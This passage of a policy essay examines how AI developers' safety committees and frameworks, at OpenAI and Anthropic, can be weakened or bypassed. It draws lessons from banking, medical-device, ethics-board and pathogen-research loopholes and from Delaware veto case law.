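Palazzolo reported the second change in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, and *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* describes the third. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) cover the last two.

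The list may look worse than it is, since most of these people kept working at OpenAI and researchers can do safety work inside other teams. A team can also fail while it still exists, as the superalignment team did. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time, but four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

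OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the disputed change, which is the strongest evidence that its safety staff still had influence. Beaumont reported that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Regardless of what happened to the preparedness team, someone at OpenAI could still find a serious fault and get management to act on it.

### Hollinger v. Black

Courts sometimes restore a committee that a more powerful party has disabled. An example is *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Hollinger was a newspaper publisher that owned the Chicago Sun-Times and London's Daily Telegraph. Conrad Black controlled about 73% of its votes through a holding company, although his economic stake was only around 15%.

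In November 2003, after an investigation into payments to him and his colleagues, Black agreed to resign as chief executive and promised to lead a search for a deal that would benefit all shareholders. Instead he secretly negotiated the sale of his holding company to David and Frederick Barclay, British businessmen who wanted the Telegraph. Hollinger's board responded in January 2004 by forming a committee of the eight directors not allied with Black and giving it the power to adopt a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover too expensive by diluting the buyer's stake.

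Black then had his holding company rewrite Hollinger's bylaws to abolish the committee and allow the board to create another only by a unanimous vote with every director present. The new bylaws also raised the quorum for most business to 80% of directors, or nine of the 11. Black, his wife and an ally held three of the seats, so they could block most business by staying away.

The judge, Leo Strine, rejected Hollinger's argument that abolishing the committee in this way broke Delaware's corporate statute. The board had created the committee by resolution, bylaws rank above resolutions, and the statute lets shareholders use bylaws to regulate how a board makes decisions. Strine still struck the bylaws down because their purpose and effect were inequitable, relying on an older Delaware principle that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". Black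 had broken his contract and his duty of loyalty to the company, and the bylaws were meant to stop the other directors from repairing the damage.

The ruling therefore depended on Black's misconduct. Strine contrasted the case with *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries* (1985), in which Delaware's Supreme Court upheld very restrictive bylaws. The majority shareholder there had done nothing wrong and was protecting itself from a board that might dilute its votes. The Supreme Court affirmed Strine's decision in April 2005, according to *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005).

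A safety committee could not count on the same protection. A board that narrowed the committee's powers for a plausible business reason, without breaking a promise or a duty, would look more like the shareholder in *Frantz*. OpenAI's SSC also rests on a board resolution, which is a weaker instrument, although the company's 2025 commitments to two attorneys general would make weakening the committee harder to defend.

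Someone also has to bring the case. Hollinger's eight independent directors could have the company sue because they were a majority of the board. Four committee members outvoted by the rest of their board may not be able to do that. The court ruled only 37 days after the board formed the committee, but a popular model can gain millions of users in that time.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their standards

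OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The earlier version let the company release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The revised version lets it release a model with "High" capability if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Both rules take safeguards into account, so they are more similar than they sound.

OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company said it would address this risk through its terms of service and usage monitoring. An outside safety researcher told them this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, but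 said he was "overall happy" to see an update.

Critics mostly objected to a clause on competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

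The clause has a sensible rationale. If criminals can already use one company's model to write malicious software, a second company prevents little harm by withholding an equally capable one. But the clause also lets a careless competitor weaken a careful company's standard, and it gives management an incentive to find that the competitor's safeguards are poor. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said in a LinkedIn message that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

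Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally went further than OpenAI's framework. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

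Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety. Finally, some of the safeguards the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The company could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

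The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The first version of the policy limited this exception to an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it. Anthropic therefore had a clause much like OpenAI's before OpenAI adopted one.

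Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also kept its existing safeguards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must approve the risk report if a decision to proceed depends partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause. This gives people outside management a say when the company uses competition to justify proceeding. But Williams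 and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

They nonetheless preferred an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also thought the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could force a costly pause. Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly breaking the commitments now showed more integrity than silently breaking them later or changing the policy right before a release.

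### A test for honest revision

One way to test a revision is to apply the old and new standards to the model awaiting a decision. If both allow its release, the revision hasn't affected that decision. If only the new one does, the revision works as an exception for that model. Someone with authority should then have to approve the exception openly, as they would an override.

This comparison works only if the company keeps running the old tests. OpenAI released o3 the day after it revised its framework, and reported that the model did not reach "High" in any of the remaining risk areas, so the new rule on "High" models made no difference. But OpenAI had just stopped assessing persuasion, so outsiders couldn't tell whether o3 would have passed the old standard in full.

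Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, the same month it prepared to let staff use Mythos Preview widely, so the timing also raises a question. The old policy required Anthropic to make a case that the risks were acceptable once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy has a single, higher threshold for automated research. Anthropic said it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels. That would make the change legitimate, but a published comparison of the two policies as applied to Mythos would have been better evidence than Anthropic's statement.

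A notice period would make the test easier to enforce. A company could publish a looser standard 90 days before it takes effect and judge any model already in testing by the old one. Stricter standards could apply immediately. The committee should also have to approve any loosening, since otherwise management can loosen the standard whenever it expects a model to fail. The main drawback is that a mistaken rule would hold up a safe model for up to three months, unless the committee agreed to a public exception.

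Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave such notice. Anthropic's revision gave up more than OpenAI's, but it was more honest because Anthropic explained its reasons more fully and admitted that it was dropping a commitment.

### When too few members are left to vote

Suppose a committee has a quorum of three, and two of its four members resign the week before a launch. The remaining two can meet, but they can't make a valid decision, even if both think the model is dangerous.

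| Rule | What the two remaining members can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless vetoed | They can't issue a veto | The model ships |
| Fail-closed default | They can't give approval | The company holds the model back |
| Quorum is a majority of members still in office | They can decide, if both attend | It depends on their votes |

If a launch can go ahead when the safety committee lacks a quorum, members who resign in protest help the launch they object to, and the board gains from leaving their seats empty. A fail-closed default blocks the launch until the committee has a quorum. The board then no longer gains from leaving seats empty, but it has a reason to appoint whoever will approve the model fastest.

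The SSC had four members in 2025, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, so two resignations would have halved it. Neither its quorum nor its default rule is public, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies.

A fail-closed default also gives individual members leverage over the company. If one of the four seats is empty, the other three members must all attend, so any one of them can stop every launch by staying away, even if the other two would have approved. If a six-week delay costs $40 million, each day of absence costs the company almost $1 million. A member could use this pressure to demand something unrelated to the model's safety, such as a larger budget or a colleague's dismissal.

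The easiest way to protect a quorum is to appoint alternates, who are ready to take an absent member's place. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of leaving during the year, independently of the others, and nobody fills the vacancies. A committee of four loses its quorum of three if two or more people leave, and the chance of that is about 5%. With two alternates, four of the six would have to leave, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. These figures understate the risk during a dispute, when people tend to leave together, as Axon's nine members did. Alternates also need to read the files regularly, or they will be voting on a model they know little about.

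Under Delaware law, a company's bylaws can also let the committee members who are present unanimously appoint a replacement for an absent member. This is more useful when a member is ill than when many resign at once, because at least one member must remain to make the appointment.

It is harder for the board to fill empty seats with allies if an outside body appoints some of the members. For example, a university or a professional body could name two of the four. But few people both understand frontier models well and have no financial tie to a developer, and an outside body may take months to choose one. If it chooses badly, neither shareholders nor the public can easily hold it to account.

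Fixed terms protect members from dismissal after an unwelcome vote. If four members serve staggered four-year terms and one term ends each year, a hostile board needs two years to replace half the committee and three to replace a majority. The board must still be able to remove a member for misconduct or persistent absence, and it should have to publish the reason. AI changes quickly, so a member's knowledge may go out of date before a four-year term ends.

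To prevent sudden departures, members could agree to stay for 60 days after they announce their resignation, or until a successor arrives if that is sooner. This wouldn't ensure that an unwilling member reads test results carefully, but most people who resign over safety would probably rather vote against the launch before leaving. OpenAI must already notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority. That duty might not cover a resignation or an unfilled seat, because neither changes the committee's formal authority.

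The rules should also name who decides if these measures fail. After 30 days without a quorum, for example, the decision could pass to a panel of outside experts whom the committee chose in advance. The company would not release the model until the panel decided. An absent member could then delay a launch by about a month plus the panel's review, and management would gain nothing from an empty committee.

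## How banks and medical companies got round similar rules

Banks and medical companies have long worked under rules with the same weak point as a safety veto. Such a rule applies only when a particular event happens, such as a loan appearing in a bank's accounts or a new device going on sale, and the company has some control over whether it happens. In seven cases from the United States, companies got round these rules in ways that match routes around a veto. Unlike most of the AI cases, these cases also include a record of what companies did after someone closed the gap.

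| Case | Step that escaped the rule | Matching route around a safety veto |
|---|---|---|
| Bank conduits | The bank kept the risk but moved the loans to a separate company | Release through an affiliate |
| Lehman's Repo 105 | The bank cut its debts for a few days around each reporting date | Timing steps around the committee's calendar |
| Split cash deposits | The customer made several deposits, each below the limit | Splitting one release into small ones |
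| "Research use only" tests | The seller's label named a use that needed no approval | Calling a release a preview or a test |
| Changes to medical devices | The maker judged its own change too small to need clearance | Calling a release a minor update |
| Ethics boards | The sponsor took a refused study to another board | Choosing a friendlier reviewer |
| Dangerous pathogen research | The agency paying for the work decided whether to refer it | Management deciding what the committee reviews |

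### Loans that left the books but not the bank

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners take the first losses. Under the international standard of the 1990s, a bank needed $8 of capital for an ordinary $100 loan. Capital is expensive, so banks looked for ways to hold loans with less of it.

One way banks got round the rules was to use conduits, companies that they set up and managed but left off their own balance sheets. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains that conduits bought loans and securities that would run for three to five years. They paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper to money market funds. This was short-term debt, mostly due within 30 days, so the conduits had to keep renewing it.

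The funds bought this paper because a bank stood behind it. Regulators required as much capital for a full credit guarantee as for the bank's own loans. For a liquidity guarantee, which was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of cash, US regulators at first required none. Unlike a credit guarantee, a liquidity guarantee lapsed if the conduit's assets went into default, but banks defined default so that this would almost never matter. The definition depended on credit ratings or late-payment rates, which change slowly, while half of the outstanding paper fell due within 28 days. Investors could therefore collect their money in full long before the guarantee lapsed.

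The amount of this paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Citigroup alone ran conduits with about $93 billion outstanding, slightly more than its main regulatory capital. In August 2007 investors began refusing to renew, and the banks had to pay. No investor with a liquidity guarantee lost anything, and only 2.5% of all the paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the conduits' assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

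Banks with little capital used more liquidity guarantees than other banks but no more credit guarantees, which gave almost the same protection without saving any capital. That difference is hard to explain except by the capital rule, though banks might also have had other reasons to use conduits, such as a wish to invest more during a boom.

The US accounting standards board was the first to try to fix the problem. It reviewed the practice after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar companies, collapsed in 2001. In December 2003 it told banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets. Seven months later the bank regulators largely cancelled the effect by letting banks leave these assets out of the main capital calculation and hold capital against only a tenth of the amount they guaranteed. A bank therefore needed 80 cents of capital for $100 of loans in a conduit,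 instead of $8.

US banks also had to pass a second, simpler test based on total assets. They got round that one by selling "expected loss notes". The accounting rule let a bank keep a conduit off its books if somebody else took the conduit's expected loss, meaning the chance of default multiplied by the loss if it happened. Suppose a conduit holds $10 billion of assets with a 0.2% chance of default, and a default would destroy half their value. The expected loss is

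0.002 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $10 million

The bank sells notes that absorb the first $10 million of losses, and $10 billion leaves its books. If a default causes a $5 billion loss, the noteholders lose $10 million and the bank has to cover the other $4.99 billion. Thirteen banks, including almost every US bank with a large conduit business, reported restructuring their conduits to avoid the new accounting rule. Conduit growth resumed in late 2004.

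Spain and Portugal had required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the bank's own books, and their banks set up no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if the purpose of conduits was to save capital. US regulators ended their exemption in 2010. Investors had already abandoned much of the market by then, so its small size afterwards is weak evidence of how well the new rule worked.

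An AI developer's equivalent of a conduit would be a nominally independent company that releases a model while the developer pays its costs, covers its legal risks and takes most of the profit. A committee would miss this arrangement if it asked only who owns the company and not who pays if things go wrong, which is the question that would have exposed the conduits.

### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, exploited the timing of its financial reports. Investors and rating agencies judged it partly by its net leverage (roughly its assets divided by its owners' money), but they saw only the figure for the last day of each quarter.

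Like other investment banks, Lehman borrowed through "repos", in which a firm hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Accountants treat an ordinary repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the borrower's books. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, more than lenders normally asked for. Under the accounting rule, a firm still controlled its securities if it held enough cash to buy replacements. Lehman reasoned that $100 would not buy back $105 of securities, so it had given up control and could record a sale. It then used the cash to pay off other debts.

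Suppose a bank has $400 billion of net assets and $25 billion of its owners' money, so its leverage is 16. If it moves $50 billion of securities out in this way and repays $50 billion of debt, it reports a leverage of 14. A week or so later it borrows again and takes the securities back, and its leverage returns to 16.

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the investigation ordered by the bankruptcy court, found that Lehman removed $38.6 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2008 and $50.38 billion at the end of the second. Lehman had found no American law firm willing to confirm that the transactions were true sales, so it relied on an opinion from Linklaters in London. Its published accounts stated that it treated all repos as loans.

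Many people inside Lehman knew about Repo 105, but the board of directors and the regulators did not. Martin Kelly, the bank's financial controller, saw "no substance to the transactions" and warned two successive finance chiefs that they could damage the bank's reputation. Bart McDade, who became chief operating officer, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email of April 2008, according to HousingWire's *Examiner finds Repo 105 helped disguise Lehman's ailing health*. Valukas did not decide whether the transactions complied with the accounting rule, because he thought Lehman's failure to disclose them could make its reports misleading even if they complied.

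The accounting board closed this loophole in 2011 by removing the replacement-cash test, but a firm could still record a repo as a sale if it ran until the securities matured. The broker MF Global used such repos to build up large, risky positions in European government debt before it failed in October 2011. The board closed that loophole in 2014. Banks also kept shrinking their repo business at the end of each quarter by ordinary means. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded by asking large banks to disclose daily averages as well as quarter-end figures.

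An average is a better fix because it works however the bank produced the dip. The same applies to a safety committee that reads a monthly report on how many outsiders are using an unreviewed model. If 40,000 people use it for the first 25 days of a month and management cuts access to 900 for the last five, the month-end count is 900, while the daily average is about 33,500.

### Cash deposits just under the limit

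Under a 1970 law, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to look for tax evasion and the profits of crime. A customer who wants to avoid a report can deposit $9,000 today and $9,000 tomorrow. Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* calls this "smurfing". The scale of smurfing is unknown because, when it succeeds, the bank files no report.

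One fix was an aggregation rule, which requires banks to count several cash deposits on one day as a single transaction if they know that the same person is behind them. The rule covers only one day, so a customer can avoid it by making the next deposit the following day.

In 1986 Congress also made the splitting itself a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans splitting transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports, even if the money is legal. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year, according to FindLaw's copy of the section.

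Congress soon had to amend the new offence. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000, bought cashier's cheques at several banks, each for less than $10,000. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting the purchases was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, which made convictions easier but also caught more people who had done little wrong. Some shopkeepers lost their savings because they had kept deposits small for convenience or on bad advice. In 2017 the Treasury's tax inspector general audited a set of seizures and found that most involved legally earned money. Congress restricted such seizures by the tax authority in 2019.

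Splitting is still one of the most common things that banks report as suspicious, so the law has not ended it, but banks can at least recognise the pattern and report it. A safety committee that sees only releases above a certain size would have no record of the smaller ones. It would also struggle even more than a prosecutor to prove why a product manager chose 900 users instead of 1,000, so it would do better to count releases together over a period much longer than a day.

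### Tests sold "for research use only"

A company that sells a laboratory test for diagnosing patients in the United States normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A test still at the research stage is exempt from most of the rules if its label says it is for research use only and not for diagnosis. Some hospital and commercial laboratories bought such tests and used them on patients anyway. There are no reliable figures, because the exemption meant nobody had to report these sales.

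In 2011 the FDA proposed a strict reading, under which makers should not sell research tests to laboratories they knew were using them for diagnosis. Makers and laboratories objected that patients with rare conditions would lose tests that had no approved version. In its final guidance in 2013, the FDA dropped that demand and said it would instead look at all the circumstances, such as how the maker advertised the test and whether it helped customers use it on patients.

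Laboratories could also avoid FDA approval by designing their own tests. For decades the FDA mostly left alone tests that a laboratory designed for its own use, and laboratories could build these from research-only materials. The FDA issued a rule to end this tolerance in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. Fourteen years after the first proposal, laboratories could still build tests from materials labeled for research and use them on patients without FDA approval.

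The FDA's list of circumstances would also help a committee judge a "research preview" of an AI model. A developer that advertises a preview to businesses, charges for it and runs a help desk is treating it as a product. But the objection about rare diseases was serious, and a committee that banned every unreviewed research release would also cut off some people with good uses for the model.

### Device changes that the maker judged to be small

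Most medium-risk medical devices reach the American market through clearance, in which the FDA checks that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. If the maker later changes the device, it needs a new clearance only when the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker judges this itself. If it decides that no clearance is needed, it writes a memo explaining why, keeps the memo in its own files and starts selling the changed device.

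In 2010 the Japanese company Olympus redesigned its duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to treat the bile ducts. The new design sealed a channel at the tip that had been hard to clean. Olympus concluded, under the FDA's own guidance, that it needed no new clearance. The FDA disagreed when it learned of the change several years later. By then hospitals were finding that drug-resistant bacteria on the scopes could survive cleaning and pass from one patient to the next. A US Senate investigation in 2016 linked sealed-channel scopes from Olympus and two competitors to at least 25 outbreaks and 250 infected patients worldwide between 2012 and 2015.

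The missing clearance may not have caused the infections. A reviewer might have approved the design anyway, since sealing the channel was meant to make the scope safer. But the company's decision removed an opportunity for someone outside it to ask for proof that hospitals could clean the new tip.

Enforcement got this one scope reviewed. Olympus applied for clearance, modified the device and received permission in January 2016. In 2018 its medical subsidiary pleaded guilty to a separate offence, failing to file required infection reports with the FDA, and the penalties came to $85 million. Contamination remained a problem with these instruments, and in 2019 the FDA urged hospitals to move to scopes with disposable parts.

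The FDA also rewrote its guidance in 2017. Makers should now compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared, and consider the combined effect of all changes since then. The equivalent for AI is to compare each new model with the last one reviewed. Since the end of 2022, a maker can also ask the FDA to approve a plan of future changes in advance, which suits software that changes every few weeks. In both systems the maker still makes the first judgment, but it has to leave a record, because FDA inspectors can ask for the memo. An AI developer that decides an update is minor may have no such record.

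### Taking a refused study to another ethics board

Researchers who want to test a drug or medical device on people generally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to the volunteers. Many universities run their own boards, but a sponsor can often pay an independent board instead, and can try another if one rejects the study.

In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported "a few situations" in which sponsors or researchers had switched institutional review boards without telling the second board about the first. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) explains that the inspector general worried the second board would not know what had troubled the first. The inspector general did not object to second opinions themselves. The FDA asked for comments on a rule that would make sponsors disclose earlier reviews.

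Supporters argued that boards were "operating in a vacuum", as one hospital official wrote in a comment quoted in *Under scrutiny*. Opponents said there was no evidence of a problem. The FDA also faced awkward questions about whether approvals counted as well as refusals, and whether a request for changes was a refusal. Another concern was that a second board might copy a famous institution's mistake.

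The FDA dropped the idea in 2006. Most of the 55 comments came from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of board shopping, according to the agency's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), and many commenters feared extra work and delay. The FDA concluded that board shopping either did not occur or was not a big enough problem to justify a rule.

That conclusion was stronger than the evidence. The comments strongly suggested that few people had seen board shopping, but they were only weak evidence that it was rare. If a sponsor hides an earlier refusal, the second board doesn't know there is anything to report. The first board knows only that the study didn't come back, which also happens when a sponsor abandons it. The FDA itself had noted in 2002 that breaches of a disclosure rule would be hard to detect.

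Three years later, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent a study of a made-up surgical device to three independent boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reports that one board unanimously approved it after members called it "probably very safe". An employee of the second board called it "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The board that approved it had rejected one of 356 proposals in five years.

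The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for trials involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries.

Suppose each board has a one-in-three chance of approving a bad study, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three approves it is

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

Even if each board makes that mistake only one time in ten, a sponsor that tries three boards has a 27% chance of success. These rates are illustrative, because the investigators used a single study and picked boards with light paperwork. Their test shows that shopping would have worked, but it didn't measure how many sponsors did it.

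The board that approved the fake device stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed, but the wider system changed less. The share of drug research that went to independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Mergers, partly due to private equity investment, have left fewer such boards. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026) describes that investment as a possible source of conflicts of interest. The country has about 2,300 boards, and the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year, so a typical board would be inspected about once every 17 years. Neither the FDA nor the health department has assessed how well the boards protect volunteers.

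Since 2020, most research that the health department funds across several institutions has had to use a single review board. This stops the sites from getting conflicting answers, but it makes the choice of board more important.

AI developers are starting to use outside assessors and can usually choose whom to hire, too. A developer could show a model to three assessors, end the contracts of the two who object, and give the committee only the third report. The committee would have no reason to suspect anything unless it knew how many assessors had seen the model.

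### Who decides which pathogen research gets a second look

Some research makes dangerous viruses or bacteria more infectious or more deadly to understand how a pandemic might start. From 2017, agencies that funded such work through the US health department had to send a proposal to a department panel for another review if the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The agency that wanted to fund a project therefore also judged whether the panel should see it.

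By January 2023 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all from the National Institutes of Health, and its advice did not bind the agency, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes GAO's finding that the wording "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so the department could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. Three could still be the right number if little research of this kind took place, and GAO did not accuse any agency of hiding a project.

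GAO recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated" in writing. In March 2025, more than two years later, GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

A broader fix came in July 2026, when a new government policy banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. Doubtful cases go to an independent body outside the funding agencies, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

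The independent body still depends on someone to send it cases. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of the policy and notes that it puts responsibility on the lead researcher, who knows the work best. But the lead researcher usually wants the grant too. The threat of losing five years of funding gives researchers a strong reason to refer doubtful projects, but the decision to refer has shifted from the funding agency towards the applicant.

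Vague wording can also make a rule cover too much. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It is too early to say whether the new body reviews more of the projects that need review than the old panel did.

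An AI safety committee that has received three referrals in six years is in the same position as the old panel. It needs to see some of the projects that management decided not to refer.

### Where the activity went after each repair

The conduits are the clearest case of a rule change that moved an activity instead of ending it. The accounting board changed the test for what belonged on a bank's books, and within months banks were selling notes designed to pass the new test. The other cases support this less directly. MF Global switched to its version of the repo for reasons other than the accounting board closing off Lehman's version, and laboratories were designing their own tests long before the FDA looked at research labels. In those two cases, regulators dealt with one form of the activity while another was already in use.

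The Spanish and Portuguese capital rule targets a bank's exposure to loss, and the daily averages for repos target its borrowing over the whole quarter. Both address the quantity the regulator cared about, regardless of how the bank arranged it. Rules like these are harder to escape, but they also catch people who weren't trying to escape anything. Broad rules meant to stop others burdened shopkeepers with small deposits and tuberculosis researchers.

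One authority can also undo another's fix, as the bank regulators did with their exemption for conduits. At an AI developer, a committee could tighten its definition of a release, and the board that employs it could then approve a policy exempting previews.

The seven cases are a biased sample because they came to light when a firm collapsed, patients fell ill or auditors investigated. Companies may be getting round other rules without anyone noticing, and some repairs may have worked so well that nobody wrote about them.

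### Where the comparison with AI fails

The largest difference is that outside investigators have more power than a company's own safety committee. FDA inspectors can visit a factory and read its files, prosecutors can ask for prison sentences, and Valukas could search Lehman's emails and question its executives. A safety committee can ask questions and refuse a release, but if it discovers that management has got round it, it can't fine anyone, and its members may have to keep the discovery confidential. Even investigators with stronger powers often discovered the evasion late. Lehman's regulators learned about Repo 105 only after the bank had failed.

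A committee does have some advantages. It doesn't need an act of Congress to change its rules, and it doesn't have to prove anyone's intentions to a jury before asking to see a model. It could adopt a new definition of a release at its next meeting, if the board gave it that authority.

A loophole in an AI safety veto would have to be closed much faster than the one Lehman used. Lehman used Repo 105 for about seven years, and the accounting board took almost three more to close the loophole. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned to release its successor the following month. At that pace, a repair that took even one year would come several models too late.

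Another difference is that someone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost without persuading anybody. Conduits could grow only as far as investors were willing to lend to them. Lehman tried to use Repo 105 for assets that were hard to sell, but could not find anyone to take them. Olympus had to build each scope, and hospitals could send them back.

Banking and AI also differ in who bears the losses. Banks that kept the risk of their conduits lost money on them in 2007 and 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt. The prospect of such losses didn't stop banks from getting round the rules, but it gave their owners a reason to care whether they did. If an AI developer gets round its safety committee and releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals' computer systems, most of the damage falls on the hospitals and their patients.

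## Drafting a veto that covers disguised and indirect releases

The Spanish capital rule was hard to escape because it was based on a bank's exposure to loss, wherever the bank had put the loans. A safety veto can be hard to escape for the same reason if its scope depends on who can use a model and what the model can do. But courts may interpret veto rights narrowly, as investors in Delaware companies have learned.

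### Investors whose vote a merger bypassed

Owners of preferred stock (shares that pay out before ordinary ones but usually carry few votes) can often block changes to a company's charter that would hurt them. Like a safety committee, they hold a veto that management would sometimes prefer to avoid.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) concerned a merger planned by Avatex, a company in poor financial health. In April 1998 Avatex set up a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that it would merge into Xetava. The subsidiary would then take the name Avatex, and the old charter would disappear. The preferred stockholders would receive about 73% of the new ordinary shares, although they claimed that all of the company's value belonged to them.

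The old charter required the consent of two-thirds of one class of these investors for any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of its terms, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A lower court held that they had no vote because the harm would come from the conversion of their shares, not from an amendment. The Supreme Court reversed. In a consolidation, two companies dissolve into a new one and both old charters cease to exist, so drafters who included the word "consolidation" must have meant to protect investors against losing the whole charter as well as against edits to it.

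Avatex had another class of preferred stock with a vote on amendments, but that class had no vote on the deal because its terms lacked the words about mergers. The company had also created a third class with a vote on almost any merger, though nobody held those shares.

Benchmark Capital, a venture capital firm, had a veto that didn't explicitly cover mergers. It had invested $25 million in Juniper Financial, a credit card company, and together with the other early investors it had a vote on any new shares that ranked above theirs. In 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, which only its controlling shareholder, the Canadian bank CIBC, would provide. Juniper considered amending its charter but realised that the early investors could block this, so it rewrote the charter through a merger with a subsidiary created for the purpose. The early investors' stake would fall from about 29% to 7%,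 and their claim on Juniper's assets in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million.

In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to stop Juniper's merger the day before it was due. The veto clause that Benchmark relied on didn't mention mergers. Adding "or otherwise" would probably not have helped, since the court had held in 1992 that a clause on changes made by amendment "or otherwise" did not cover a merger. A neighbouring clause in Juniper's charter did restrict some mergers, which suggested that the drafters had not meant Benchmark's clause to do so.

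Delaware lawyers call the underlying doctrine independent legal significance. The state's statute has one procedure for amending a charter and another for merging, and a company that follows one doesn't have to satisfy the other, even if the result is the same. The advantage is that everyone can tell from a transaction's form which votes it needs. The doctrine can also stop a minority from demanding a high price for its consent. Juniper predicted that without CIBC's money it would be liquidated, in which case the early investors would have received almost nothing.

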